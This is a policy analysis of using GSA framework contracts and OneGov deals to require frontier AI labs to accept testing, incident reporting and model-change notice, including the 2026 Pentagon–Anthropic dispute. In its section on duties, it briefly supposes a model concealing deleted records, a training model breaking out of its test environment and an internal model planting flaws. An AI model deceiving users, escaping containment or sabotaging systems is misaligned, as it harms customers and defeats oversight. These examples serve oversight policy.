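# Using US Government Framework Contracts to Require Frontier AI Safety Measures

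## How the US government buys frontier AI

US government agencies buy models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI. They make most of these purchases through framework contracts, which set terms and prices in advance for orders that agencies place later. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, runs the largest set of these contracts. Since August 2025 it has used them to offer frontier models across the government, at first for a dollar or less.

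Because a framework contract sets the terms for every agency that orders under it, GSA can change them for all of those agencies at once. The government could therefore use framework contracts to put safety duties on frontier labs without a new AI statute, by declining to buy from labs that refuse them. In September 2026 GSA said its agreements had expanded access to AI tools for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. But a contract's duties bind only the company that signs it, and a company other than OpenAI or Anthropic signed the first big deals for ChatGPT and Claude.

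### The types of contract

The main legal form of framework contract is the indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contract, or IDIQ. The government and a vendor agree on what the vendor will sell, at what prices and on what terms, and the government promises to buy a small minimum. Agencies decide how much more to buy, and when, as they place orders. Many agencies run IDIQs only for their own use.

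GSA's Multiple Award Schedule (MAS, or "the schedule") is a standing set of IDIQs with thousands of vendors, covering commercial products and services and open to all federal agencies. Vendors can apply to join at any time. The schedule appeals to buyers because it saves time. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Get Approval for Civilian Contracts* (2025) explained when the three companies' products joined the schedule that agencies can use its existing terms instead of spending months negotiating their own, as they ordinarily would.

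A government-wide acquisition contract, or GWAC, is also an IDIQ that any agency may use, but it covers only information technology, and the White House budget office must designate the agency that runs it. Companies usually win places on a GWAC in one large competition, after which no new companies can join for some years. NASA's SEWP, a long-running contract for hardware and software, is a well-known example.

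A blanket purchase agreement (BPA) works more like a charge account. An agency that expects to buy the same thing repeatedly agrees on terms with a vendor, often under the vendor's schedule contract and at a further discount, and then places orders as needs arise. The agreement itself does not commit anyone to a purchase.

The Pentagon can also use "other transaction" agreements. Congress allows these for research, prototypes and the production that follows a successful prototype, and the Pentagon and the company can negotiate nearly all the terms from scratch. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's GSA seals major Google contract offering Gemini AI to agencies*. The OpenAI and Anthropic awards were other transaction agreements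 for prototypes.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government-wide rulebook for purchasing, governs all of these vehicles except other transaction agreements. GSA has its own supplement to the FAR, the GSAR. A safety term that GSA added to the schedule would therefore apply to many civilian orders but not to the Pentagon's prototype agreements.

### The path of one order

The $1 offer for Claude, which GSA announced in August 2025, is a good example because a competitor's challenge made the paperwork public. An order under that offer went roughly as follows.

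1. GSA already had a schedule contract with Carahsoft Technology Corp., a large reseller of software and other technology. GAO, the Government Accountability Office, which hears protests over federal contracts, identified it as contract 47QSWA18D008F. The "18" in that number stands for fiscal year 2018 and the "D" for indefinite delivery, so the contract is some four years older than ChatGPT.
2. GSA modified Carahsoft's contract to put two versions of Claude on it, Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government, at $1 for one year. Carahsoft's *GSA OneGov Initiative*, a one-page buying guide, told agencies that they could get the price only on Carahsoft's schedule.
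3. An agency that wanted Claude had its security staff look for approval under FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves the security of cloud services before agencies use them. Its contracting officer then followed the ordering rules in subpart 8.4 of the FAR. GSA's *OneGov IT* page tells buyers that these rules still apply to pre-negotiated deals, so that an agency has to obtain quotes and document a fair opportunity for other vendors.
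4. The contracting officer issued an order to Carahsoft. The order took its terms from the schedule contract, and the agency owed its dollar to Carahsoft.
5. Carahsoft obtained the service from Anthropic under a private agreement between the two companies, and Anthropic opened the accounts. The agency's staff were now typing into a model that ran on machines under the control of Anthropic or its cloud suppliers.

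An agency's purchase of Claude through GSA involves three contracts: one between GSA and the reseller Carahsoft, one between the agency and Carahsoft (the order), and one between Carahsoft and Anthropic. As Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA's $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025) pointed out, GSA signed with the reseller for both Claude and ChatGPT, although it publicly presented the Claude deal as an agreement with Anthropic.

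Ask Sage, a small AI company in Virginia, protested both deals, arguing that they materially expanded Carahsoft's contract. GAO dismissed both protests. In its decision on ChatGPT, GAO (2025) treated the modification of an existing schedule contract as contract administration, which it does not review. GAO also found that Ask Sage had no standing. According to Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025), Ask Sage's products were on the same Carahsoft contract, which made the company a supplier or subcontractor and not a potential bidder. OpenAI and Anthropic were in the same legal position on that contract, as suppliers to Carahsoft, a software reseller.

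The ruling also shows how easily GSA can alter an existing schedule contract. A competitor can get a hearing by arguing that a change goes beyond the scope of the original contract, an exception LexBlog traces to the Competition in Contracting Act. Otherwise, GSA and the contract holder decide between themselves whether to add a new product or price.

Agencies can also get models through routes that involve the lab less directly. An agency that builds its own tools can use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service or Google's Vertex AI, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026). Its contract is then with a cloud company or a reseller of that company's services. FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* reported in August 2025 that labs had been selling through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds while they waited for their own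 FedRAMP approval. GSA also runs a shared platform, USAi, which charges agencies a platform fee and passes on the cost of the models they use. An agency can also authorise one of its contractors, by letter, to order from the schedule on OneGov terms, so the model's user may not be a government employee.

An agency that buys an AI product directly from the vendor may still have no contract with the developer of the underlying model. In November 2025, GSA signed its first direct OneGov agreement with an AI platform, Perplexity, which lets agencies order the company's research tool from the company itself (GSA, 2025). Perplexity is the main contractor, but its product runs on models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as its own, so a civil servant could be using Claude under a contract to which Anthropic is not a party.

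GSA's *OneGov FAQs* (2026) calls the agency's use of resellers an "intentional transition period" and says it plans to move more offers to direct contracts with the makers over time. The labs' newest deals allow direct purchase. OpenAI's lets agencies buy from the company, from resellers or through cloud marketplaces. Anthropic tells agencies that they can buy from it directly now and through cloud providers at the same discount in the coming months. Yet in late November 2026 GSA was still sending agencies to a reseller for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and xAI's Grok. Anyone drafting a safety term therefore has to assume that some orders will go directly to the lab but many will go through intermediaries.

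### The OneGov deals

OneGov is GSA's programme of government-wide deals with technology makers. It began in April 2025 on the principle that the government should act as a single buyer for common technology, and by December it had produced 19 agreements, according to GSA's *End of Year OneGov Update* (2025). GSA negotiates a price and some standard terms with the maker, and agencies generally take up the offer through the schedule, so OneGov is not another type of contract.

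GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to the schedule on 5 August 2025. The first price cut came the next day, when GSA (2025) announced that OpenAI would offer ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year, with unlimited use of advanced models for a further 60 days. The schedule price had been $191 per user per year, so an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000, a GSA spokesperson said in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. Anthropic matched the $1 price on 12 August, and GSA (2025) extended the Claude offer to Congress and the courts, subject to their approval. Google followed on 21 August with Gemini for Government at $0.47 per agency, which GSA (2025) described as valid through 2026. Perplexity later offered a price of $0.25, and xAI $0.42.

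These were trial prices. Laura Stanton, then acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, later said that agencies had wanted to try the technology before committing to a lengthy acquisition. On 27 February 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, GSA removed the company from the schedule, and its purchasing chief at the time declared the OneGov deal terminated, as Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reported. GSA reversed the removal after a federal court issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March.

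By September 2026 the offers for all three labs' products were running out, and the labs responded differently. OpenAI moved first, announcing a new agreement on 10 September that replaced the flat $1 price with half-price tokens, the small units of text labs use to measure model usage. The agreement runs for 27 months, from 1 October 2026 to the end of 2028. Agencies pay no platform fee and have no minimum commitment, and OpenAI also waived a licence fee of $15 per user per month (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). State, local and tribal governments can buy on the same terms.

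Anthropic extended its old price by a month, to 31 October (Will 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). On 27 October it too switched to metered pricing, with 40% off. Google has so far kept its flat fee. It extended the $0.47 offer in September and, when that extension lapsed on 15 November, extended it again to 28 February 2027 (Will 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

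The offers below, from GSA's *Buy SI* page, were open to agencies in late November 2026. GSA now writes "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI".

| Company and product | Price | Ends | Eligible buyers | How to order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Enterprise | 40% off tokens | January 2029 | Federal, state, local, territorial, tribal | Reseller |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Enterprise | 50% off tokens | December 2028 | Federal, state, local, territorial, tribal | Reseller |
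| Google, Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 | Federal | Reseller |
| xAI, Grok for Government | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 | Federal | Reseller |
| Perplexity, Enterprise Pro for Government | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 | Federal | Directly, on GSA's online store |

Under metered pricing, the government could pay substantial sums instead of a nominal fee. Anthropic estimates that its discounts will save the government $1 billion. If that estimate assumes the 40% discount throughout, it implies purchases worth $2.5 billion at list price, for which government buyers would pay about $1.5 billion. The agreement has no minimum, so no one has committed to spending that amount. The bills will also be hard to forecast. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, cites warnings from the analyst firms Gartner and Forrester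 that vendors disclose too little about how they count tokens and that a few heavy users can account for most of the cost.

Public descriptions of these deals differ on basic terms. GSA announced the first Claude offer at $1 per agency, and Carahsoft's guide also priced it per organisation, but GSA's *OneGov Agreements* (2026) listed the price in May as $1 per user. The same list gave the offer's end date as 10 August 2026, while Carahsoft gave 30 September. GSA had promised agencies Anthropic's "frontier models", but the small print in Carahsoft's guide limited the $1 price to the base versions of Haiku and Sonnet, which are not the company's most capable models. The modified schedule contract and the agency's own order, rather than press releases, determine what an agency can insist on, so a safety duty will have force only if it is in those documents.

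### Three duties, and how far they reach

GSA already attaches conditions to OneGov. It says makers must meet federal standards on cybersecurity, data protection and sourcing to take part, and the new OpenAI agreement incorporates a set of GSA's AI terms meant to safeguard government data. A GSA contract clause on large language models, GSAR 552.239-7001, took effect on 19 October 2026. However, GSA's stated aim for OneGov is to adopt commercial terms wherever possible and to limit government-specific requirements to those that are "truly essential". Anyone proposing a safety duty therefore has to show that it meets that standard.

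Three duties have a plausible claim, because each would give the government something that an ordinary customer of a hosted model lacks.

An evaluation duty would require the lab to let the buyer test the model or have a specialist test it. The obvious specialist is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology that tests AI models for the government. GSA advises agencies to try products in sandboxes and pilot programmes before large purchases, but a pilot mostly shows whether the product does the agency's own work well. It is a poor way to find out whether the model would help someone break into a power company.

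An incident-reporting duty would require the lab to tell the government when something goes wrong. Agencies see only what happens in their own accounts. Without this duty, they would learn from the news if the same model misbehaved for a bank or inside the lab.

The remaining duty is to give notice when the model changes. GSA advertised "continuous updates" as a benefit of the first Claude deal, and for most purposes they are. But they also mean that an agency may test one model in March and its staff may be using a different one in June, under the same product name and contract line.

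Each of these duties can be narrow or broad, and much of the argument over them is about scope. The narrowest version covers the *delivered service*, meaning what the agency receives. A lab might, for instance, have to tell an agency within three days that a fault in Claude for Government had shown the agency's records to another customer. A broader version covers the *underlying model* wherever people use it. If CAISI tests whether the model behind ChatGPT Enterprise can assist cyberattacks, the result matters to the public as much as to the agency, because OpenAI may be serving the same model to both. The broadest version covers *company conduct*, meaning what the lab does in training and in its internal use of AI. For example, a lab might have to report that a model still in training had broken out of its test environment, even though no agency had bought that model and perhaps none ever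 would.

Many of the dangers that most worry AI safety researchers arise from a company's conduct before it puts a model on sale. Duties covering that conduct have the weakest connection to what the agency is buying, and they are also where buying through a reseller causes the most trouble. A reseller such as Carahsoft can tell whether an order has gone through and whether the accounts work, but it can't see Anthropic's training runs. Any promise it made to the government about them would be only as reliable as whatever Anthropic had promised Carahsoft.

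## What the law lets a buyer require

GSA can lawfully require testing of an AI model that it buys. It probably cannot use a purchasing contract to make a lab disclose how it uses a model it has never sold, and Congress would have to pass a statute for that. A duty to report incidents at other customers falls between these two, and GSA could defend a narrowly drafted one.

Nobody has a right to a government contract, and the Supreme Court held in 1940 that the government may choose its suppliers and set its terms. But GSA and the president get their purchasing powers from statutes, and a company can challenge a condition in court if it strays too far from those statutes' purpose.

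### The "economy and efficiency" test

Most policy conditions in federal contracts rest on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, or Property Act. Congress passed it after a commission recommended that the government modernise its buying. The Act created GSA, set the goal of an "economical and efficient system" of procurement, and let the president issue the policies and directives he thought necessary to carry it out. The Act also gives GSA the power to write its own contracting rules, and GSA (2021) cited that power when it corrected a batch of clauses in the GSAR.

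The wording is loose, and presidents have used the Act for purposes it does not mention. Between 1953 and 1964, for example, it was the only statute that could have supported the orders against discrimination by federal contractors.

The test that courts apply comes from *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Kahn* (1979), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In November 1978, President Carter set voluntary limits on wage and price increases for the whole economy. Pay was to rise by no more than 7% a year, and a company's prices were to rise half a percentage point more slowly than before. From February 1979, companies signing federal contracts worth more than $5 million had to certify that they were complying. A company that broke the limits could lose its contract and its eligibility for others. Officials expected the rule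 to cover about $50 billion of purchasing. Labour unions sued, arguing that Carter had no power to impose it.

The court upheld the programme by six votes to three. It found a "sufficiently close nexus" between the condition and the goals of economy and efficiency, because contractors that held their prices down would charge the government less, and lower inflation would cut its costs later. The majority accepted that an agency might occasionally have to pass over the lowest bidder. It also warned that it was not writing the president "a blank check".

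*Kahn* is useful to anyone drafting an AI safety duty. The court read "economy" and "efficiency" to include the quality and suitability of what the government buys, and a model evaluation can measure both. It also accepted that Carter's limits applied to a company's dealings with all its customers, not only the government. But Carter could show where the savings would come from, which is much harder to do for a requirement that a lab report on its training runs.

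President Clinton relied on the same Act in March 1995 to protect strikers. His order barred agencies from awarding contracts over $100,000 to employers that permanently replaced workers on a lawful strike. He argued in the order that permanent replacements prolong strikes and deprive a contractor of its experienced staff, so the government gets worse work. The Justice Department supported the order by citing the "broad-ranging authority" that the court in *Kahn* had found in the Act.

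The D.C. Circuit struck down the order in *Chamber of Commerce of U.S. v. Reich* (1996), holding that it conflicted with the National Labor Relations Act, which lets employers hire permanent replacements. Congress had considered changing that law in 1993, but the bill failed. After losing, the government cited a section of the Property Act that makes purchasing authority "paramount" to authority under other laws. In a further opinion, the judges noted that the government had already conceded that an order could not conflict with a prohibition in another statute.

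The government has also argued that courts should review purchasing conditions more leniently, because a company that dislikes them can sell elsewhere. The D.C. Circuit (2003) rejected that argument, at least for labour law, in *UAW-Labor Employment and Training Corp. v. Chao*, although it upheld the order at issue, which required contractors to post notices about workers' rights. In the court's view, a government that sets broad policy through its contracts is acting as a regulator, not as an ordinary customer. Framework contracts are attractive mainly because GSA can change terms for every agency at once, but a term that applies so widely looks like regulation.

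Congress has not passed a general statute on frontier AI, so for now a frontier lab has no equivalent of the National Labor Relations Act to invoke against safety requirements in a government contract. The rulings on President Biden's vaccine mandate are a more immediate problem for those requirements.

In September 2021, President Biden ordered agencies to put Covid-19 safety terms into their contracts. The terms required contractors' staff to get vaccinated if they worked on a federal contract or shared a workplace with people who did. The government argued that sick workers cause delays and raise costs. State governments led the lawsuits against the mandate, and these succeeded "almost universally", according to a survey of the cases on vLex, a legal database.

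In *State of Georgia, et al v. President of the United States* (2022), the Eleventh Circuit agreed that the challengers would probably win, concluding that the mandate went beyond the president's authority under the Property Act. But it narrowed a nationwide injunction to protect only the states and the contractors' association that had sued, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2022) explained. The Sixth Circuit put the objection most clearly in *Kentucky v. Biden* (2022), reasoning that Congress wanted the government's purchasing system to be efficient but did not give the president power over the efficiency of contractors' own operations. The Ninth Circuit upheld the mandate in April 2023. Biden revoked it the following month, and the court later vacated its ruling as moot.

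These rulings are hard to reconcile with *Kahn*, since healthier workers might save the government money in much the same way as smaller pay rises. *Kahn* still binds courts in the D.C. Circuit, but a challenger can often sue elsewhere. GSA would therefore be unwise to defend a safety duty with a long chain of reasoning about eventual savings.

### Commercial terms, public comment and scope

Congress has also told agencies to prefer commercial products and, as far as practicable, to buy them on commercial terms. Under a 1994 statute, each clause in such a purchase should generally implement a law or executive order, or else match standard commercial practice. Bradley's memo to Commerce Department purchasing staff, *Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Class Deviation for FAR Parts 1 through 53*, lists the commercial preference among the requirements that remained after the Trump administration's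 overhaul of the FAR.

GSA's 2021 rules required its senior procurement executive to approve any clause that departed from customary commercial practice. The current executive's July 2026 rules, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses 2026), give contracting officers a list of GSA clauses for commercial purchases and let them add others only within the FAR's limits. Individual officers would struggle to write their own safety requirement under the newer rules, but GSA's policy office can add a clause to the list.

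GSA has already shown it is willing to override vendors' terms. The law firm Wiley noted in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026) that the March draft of the GSA AI clause did not mention these terms, although schedule contracts usually include them. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that the final clause takes precedence over any conflicting terms of service. A lab could object that commercial products are not normally bought this way. An executive order requiring the clause would give GSA a good answer, because the 1994 statute allows for such orders. The order itself would then have to pass the Property Act test.

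GSA must also follow section 1707 of title 41 of the US Code, which requires an agency to publish a purchasing rule for public comment if the rule relates to spending appropriated funds and has either a significant effect outside the agency or a significant cost or administrative impact on contractors. In urgent circumstances, officials can put a rule in place without prior comment, but only temporarily. In 2021 GSA skipped the comment stage for its batch of corrections because they imposed no requirements on contractors. A clause that made labs submit to tests and report incidents would impose requirements, so GSA could not use that reason to skip public comment.

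GSA asked for comments on the AI clause but did not carry out a full rulemaking. In its official notice, GSA called the June 2026 text a draft on which it wanted views before "deviation and/or formal rulemaking", although lawyers at Holland & Knight described it as "a proposed rule" in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). GSA chose a class deviation, an agency's approved departure from the purchasing regulation for a whole class of contracts. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA made several changes after receiving more than 75 comments over the summer, and that it let contracting officers use the clause before the effective date of 19 October. GSA has promised a formal rulemaking but has not set a date.

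A lab could challenge the clause by arguing that GSA should have completed the rulemaking first. GSA could reply that it had published the draft in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and had considered the comments. Even if the lab won, GSA could fix the problem by finishing the process, so the challenge would delay a safety duty but not prevent it.

Class deviations are normal now because the administration is using them to carry out its whole overhaul of the FAR. Both Koses and Bradley told their staff that a deviation stays in force until officials rescind it or write it into the regulation. GSA can therefore adopt a safety clause quickly, but a later administration could drop it almost as quickly. The overhaul gives GSA more control over the rules for ordering from the schedule by moving them out of the FAR and into GSA's own supplement. But White House policy is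 to minimise purchasing rules that lack a basis in statute or executive order, unless they are essential to sound procurement.

Competition law also bars an agency from expanding an existing contract to cover work that it should have opened to other bidders. Ask Sage's attempt to use this rule against the $1 deals for Claude and ChatGPT shows how hard the rule is to enforce.

Ask Sage first complained about Claude in August 2025, arguing that charging $1 for a year's unlimited use was inconsistent with commercial practice and risked locking agencies in to one vendor. It also alleged that Claude did not meet export-control requirements for military technology. Ask Sage later protested Google's deal on the same basic grounds, according to Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025). It argued that GSA had materially expanded Carahsoft's contract only after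 asking for the Claude protest to be dismissed.

GAO dismissed the protests without deciding whether that was true, because Ask Sage was only a supplier to Carahsoft. Ask Sage had replied that it competed with Anthropic for sales under the same contract. In *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), its decision on the Claude deal, GAO accepted that a supplier might lose sales but did not consider that a direct enough interest.

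A safety term would probably survive a scope challenge, even from a company with standing. For example, GSA would still be buying Claude if it also obtained the right to have CAISI test the model. A modification that paid a lab to run a large research programme on AI risk would be more vulnerable, because other companies could have bid for that work. Labs that objected to a safety term would, as Carahsoft's suppliers, have to refuse it or sue on other grounds.

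### Three sample duties

Suppose GSA required OpenAI to let CAISI test ChatGPT Enterprise before agencies used it. That requirement would have strong legal support because it concerns the quality and suitability of what the government is buying, which *Kahn* treated as ordinary purchasing concerns. GSA's AI clause already reserves the right to run automated assessments of a model, including for safety.

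The legal case for requiring a test weakens as the test moves away from the agency's own use of the model. Testing whether the model leaks records or obeys malicious instructions hidden in a document plainly concerns the service, while testing whether it could help a terrorist make a pathogen mainly concerns public safety. GSA would have a better chance of defending the pathogen test if it tied the danger to the agency, for instance by showing that someone could misuse a government account.

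Suppose that the model behind ChatGPT Enterprise deletes a bank's records and conceals the fact, and GSA wants OpenAI to report it within days. The incident happened outside the government's contract, but the agency is running the same model, which could fail there in the same way. *Kahn* also supports applying a condition to a contractor's dealings with other customers.

GSA could probably defend a duty to report only faults that might recur in the agency's service. A duty to report every incident at every customer would look more like a national reporting scheme. It could also conflict with the lab's confidentiality promises to those customers, and it would be harder to reconcile with the preference for commercial terms. Either version would go further than GSA has so far. The final AI clause passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. Will reported that Nvidia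 had argued for this limit over the summer.

The weakest of the sample duties concerns internal use. Suppose a lab uses a model only to write its own code, and GSA wants to know how many copies are running and what the lab allows them to do. The government is not buying that model, so its quality and suitability have no direct bearing on the purchase. GSA could argue that an accident inside the lab might interrupt the supply of the models it does buy, or that a misbehaving internal model might plant flaws in them. These worries are reasonable, but most courts that heard the government make a similar argument about sick workers were not persuaded.

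GSA's AI clause does not cover tools that a contractor uses only internally, unless the contracting officer identifies them. A general duty to disclose the internal use of unreleased models would probably need a statute. Without one, GSA might still be able to require disclosure when an unreleased model handles agency records or helps to run Claude for Government, because it would be asking about a service it had bought.

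These limits matter most when GSA imposes a term on an unwilling company. A lab that accepts a duty in return for a good deal has little reason to sue, and Ask Sage's failure shows how few outsiders can get a challenge heard. GSA can therefore get more by negotiating terms than by imposing them, although Anthropic's litigation over the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation has tested how far the government may go in punishing a company that refuses.

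### Legislation

Congress could impose all three duties on frontier labs directly, including labs that sell nothing to the government. But a statute on frontier AI could also restrict what GSA can do through contracts. If the statute required officials to go to court to block a model, for example, a lab could cite *Reich* to challenge a purchasing condition requiring it to withhold the model from all its customers. Legislators who want GSA to keep that option would need to write it into the bill.

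## How much bargaining power the government has, and how it has used it

The government is a small customer for a frontier lab. The Claude sales Anthropic expects to make to agencies under its new GSA deal would equal about 1% of its current revenue. A lab could therefore refuse a safety term and lose little revenue.

The government can still hurt a lab by shutting it out of military work and scaring off its private customers. In 2026 the Pentagon did both to Anthropic, but to get it to drop two safety restrictions rather than accept new ones. Anthropic refused, and eight months later it signed a new deal with GSA.

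### The money at stake

Anthropic's Pentagon agreement has a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year on average (Tillipman 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*). That is at most about 1% of Anthropic's revenue at the end of 2025, when its sales were running at about $9 billion a year (Patience 2026, *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*). In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $200 million every 26 hours (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, citing Bloomberg).

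The table compares several measures of government business with $67 billion, which is Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four.

| Measure | Amount | Share of $67 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Pentagon agreement, at its ceiling | $100 million a year | 0.15% |
| ChatGPT at the old schedule price for everyone with access to OneGov AI | $650 million a year | 1% |
| Purchases implied by Anthropic's estimate for its new GSA deal | $670 million a year | 1% |
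| All OneGov savings up to August 2026 | $1.6 billion in total | 2.4% |

The ChatGPT figure is the old price of $191 per user multiplied by 3.4 million people. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) reports that a GSA official said in May that OneGov's AI offers had reached that many people. The estimate for the new Claude deal spreads about $1.5 billion of purchases, including those by state and local buyers, over 27 months.

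The $1.6 billion savings figure is the least reliable guide to what the labs could earn. It comes to about $470 for each of the 3.4 million people, but it covers every OneGov deal, including those for ordinary software. It also overstates lost sales, because many agencies would have bought less at full price. Even if Anthropic had received the entire amount in one year, that would have been a small part of its revenue.

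While Anthropic was charging $1, it earned almost nothing from those accounts. Refusing a GSA term would have saved it the cost of running the models, and its main loss would have been the chance to turn federal staff into paying users later. The labs have more to lose under metered pricing, but the new agreements have no minimum purchase, so a lab that accepts a burdensome safety term isn't guaranteed any extra sales.

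Investors would also struggle to make Anthropic accept a contract term for the sake of government sales. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing to sell shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation that must balance stockholders' financial interests against its purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust with no financial stake will generally elect a majority of the board, and the founders' company will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

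### Other sources of power

Bargaining power depends on which side can more easily walk away, and walking away is getting harder for federal agencies. Tillipman, who directs government procurement law studies at George Washington University, warned in a March paper that agencies' leverage "will not survive renewal", FedScoop reported. She was worried more about habit than technical barriers, because staff who have built up months of projects in one tool don't want to move them. If an agency withdraws the tool, some may turn to personal accounts, which the government's contract terms don't cover. In a Thomson Reuters survey, 27% of government professionals said they already used AI tools that their organisation had not approved.

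The autumn renewals suggest that GSA kept some leverage. OpenAI accepted GSA's data-protection terms and a steep discount, and GSA could have turned to rival offers. GSA's Laura Stanton argues that agencies lose leverage when they buy separately and end up with different terms. A safety requirement would also work better if all agencies imposed it, because a lab could not avoid it by selling to a less demanding agency.

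The Pentagon can offer AI companies classified work, which private customers cannot. Anthropic was the first frontier lab on the government's classified networks, where the military used Claude through Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform made by the software company Palantir. But the Pentagon also came to depend on the model. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders relied on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

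The government can do much more damage through a lab's other customers. Anthropic warned investors that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protections in their contracts. The company says the Pentagon's action has already cost it billions of dollars in business (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). Lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised government contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely (Law360, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*).

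Yet Anthropic's sales were running at $47 billion a year by late May, Patience reported, about five times the rate at the end of 2025. The government's pressure may have slowed that growth, but it did not stop it. Users boycotted OpenAI after it signed its own deal with the Pentagon, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store. A lab that refused to let the government test its model for dangerous abilities would probably get less public sympathy.

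State and local governments, which can buy under the new OpenAI and Anthropic deals, could make the federal government's terms more valuable. OpenAI says it has more than a million users across federal, state and local government. GSA can't require a state to buy on federal terms, but a state that orders through the same contract could benefit from a safety duty without negotiating one.

Other governments have made modest attempts to shape AI through their purchasing. In 2025 a network of public buyers supported by the European Commission published voluntary model contract clauses for AI. Since 2024 California has required vendors to disclose generative AI in what they sell to the state, and UK guidance from the same year suggests questions for bidders about their use of AI. These measures mostly concern the system the government is buying, not how a frontier lab trains its models.

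### The "any lawful use" demand

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but still barred the government from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

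In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that ruled out those bans. He gave the department 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to its contracts for AI services, so that vendors could not forbid anything the law allowed. He also told officials to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Tillipman reads this instruction as covering a model's built-in refusals as well as its contract terms. Hegseth put speed first, arguing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." A department with that policy is unlikely to choose to impose safety duties on its suppliers.

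Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the new language. Amodei refused on 26 February.

The Pentagon based its case largely on a memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes in its account of the later court opinion. Michael pointed out that Anthropic could alter Claude's guardrails and weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. He also noted that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael concluded that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding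 and said it had no back door or "kill switch".

Anthropic defended its bans by arguing that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. President Trump accused the company of trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution, in a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, argued more carefully that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential product.

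The Pentagon had good reason to worry about a model failing in the middle of an operation. But commanders can plan around a ban written into a contract, so they have more to fear from a change they don't know about. A duty to give notice of model changes would have addressed that part of Michael's concern without requiring Anthropic to permit autonomous weapons.

The government chose much harsher measures. On 27 February Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and GSA removed the company from the schedule. Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even on work unrelated to the military. He made a formal determination on 3 March, and on 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

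### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the company had rushed the deal and that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" and tied the limits on disputed uses to existing laws and Pentagon policies. Tillipman argues that the important difference from Anthropic's approach is who interprets the limits. Anthropic wanted explicit bans that it could enforce itself, while OpenAI's wording lets the Pentagon decide what the law allows. After the boycott and an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees, Altman announced an amendment on 2 March under which the Pentagon would not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of US persons. Tillipman objects that the word "intentionally" could still allow surveillance that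 results from a broader task.

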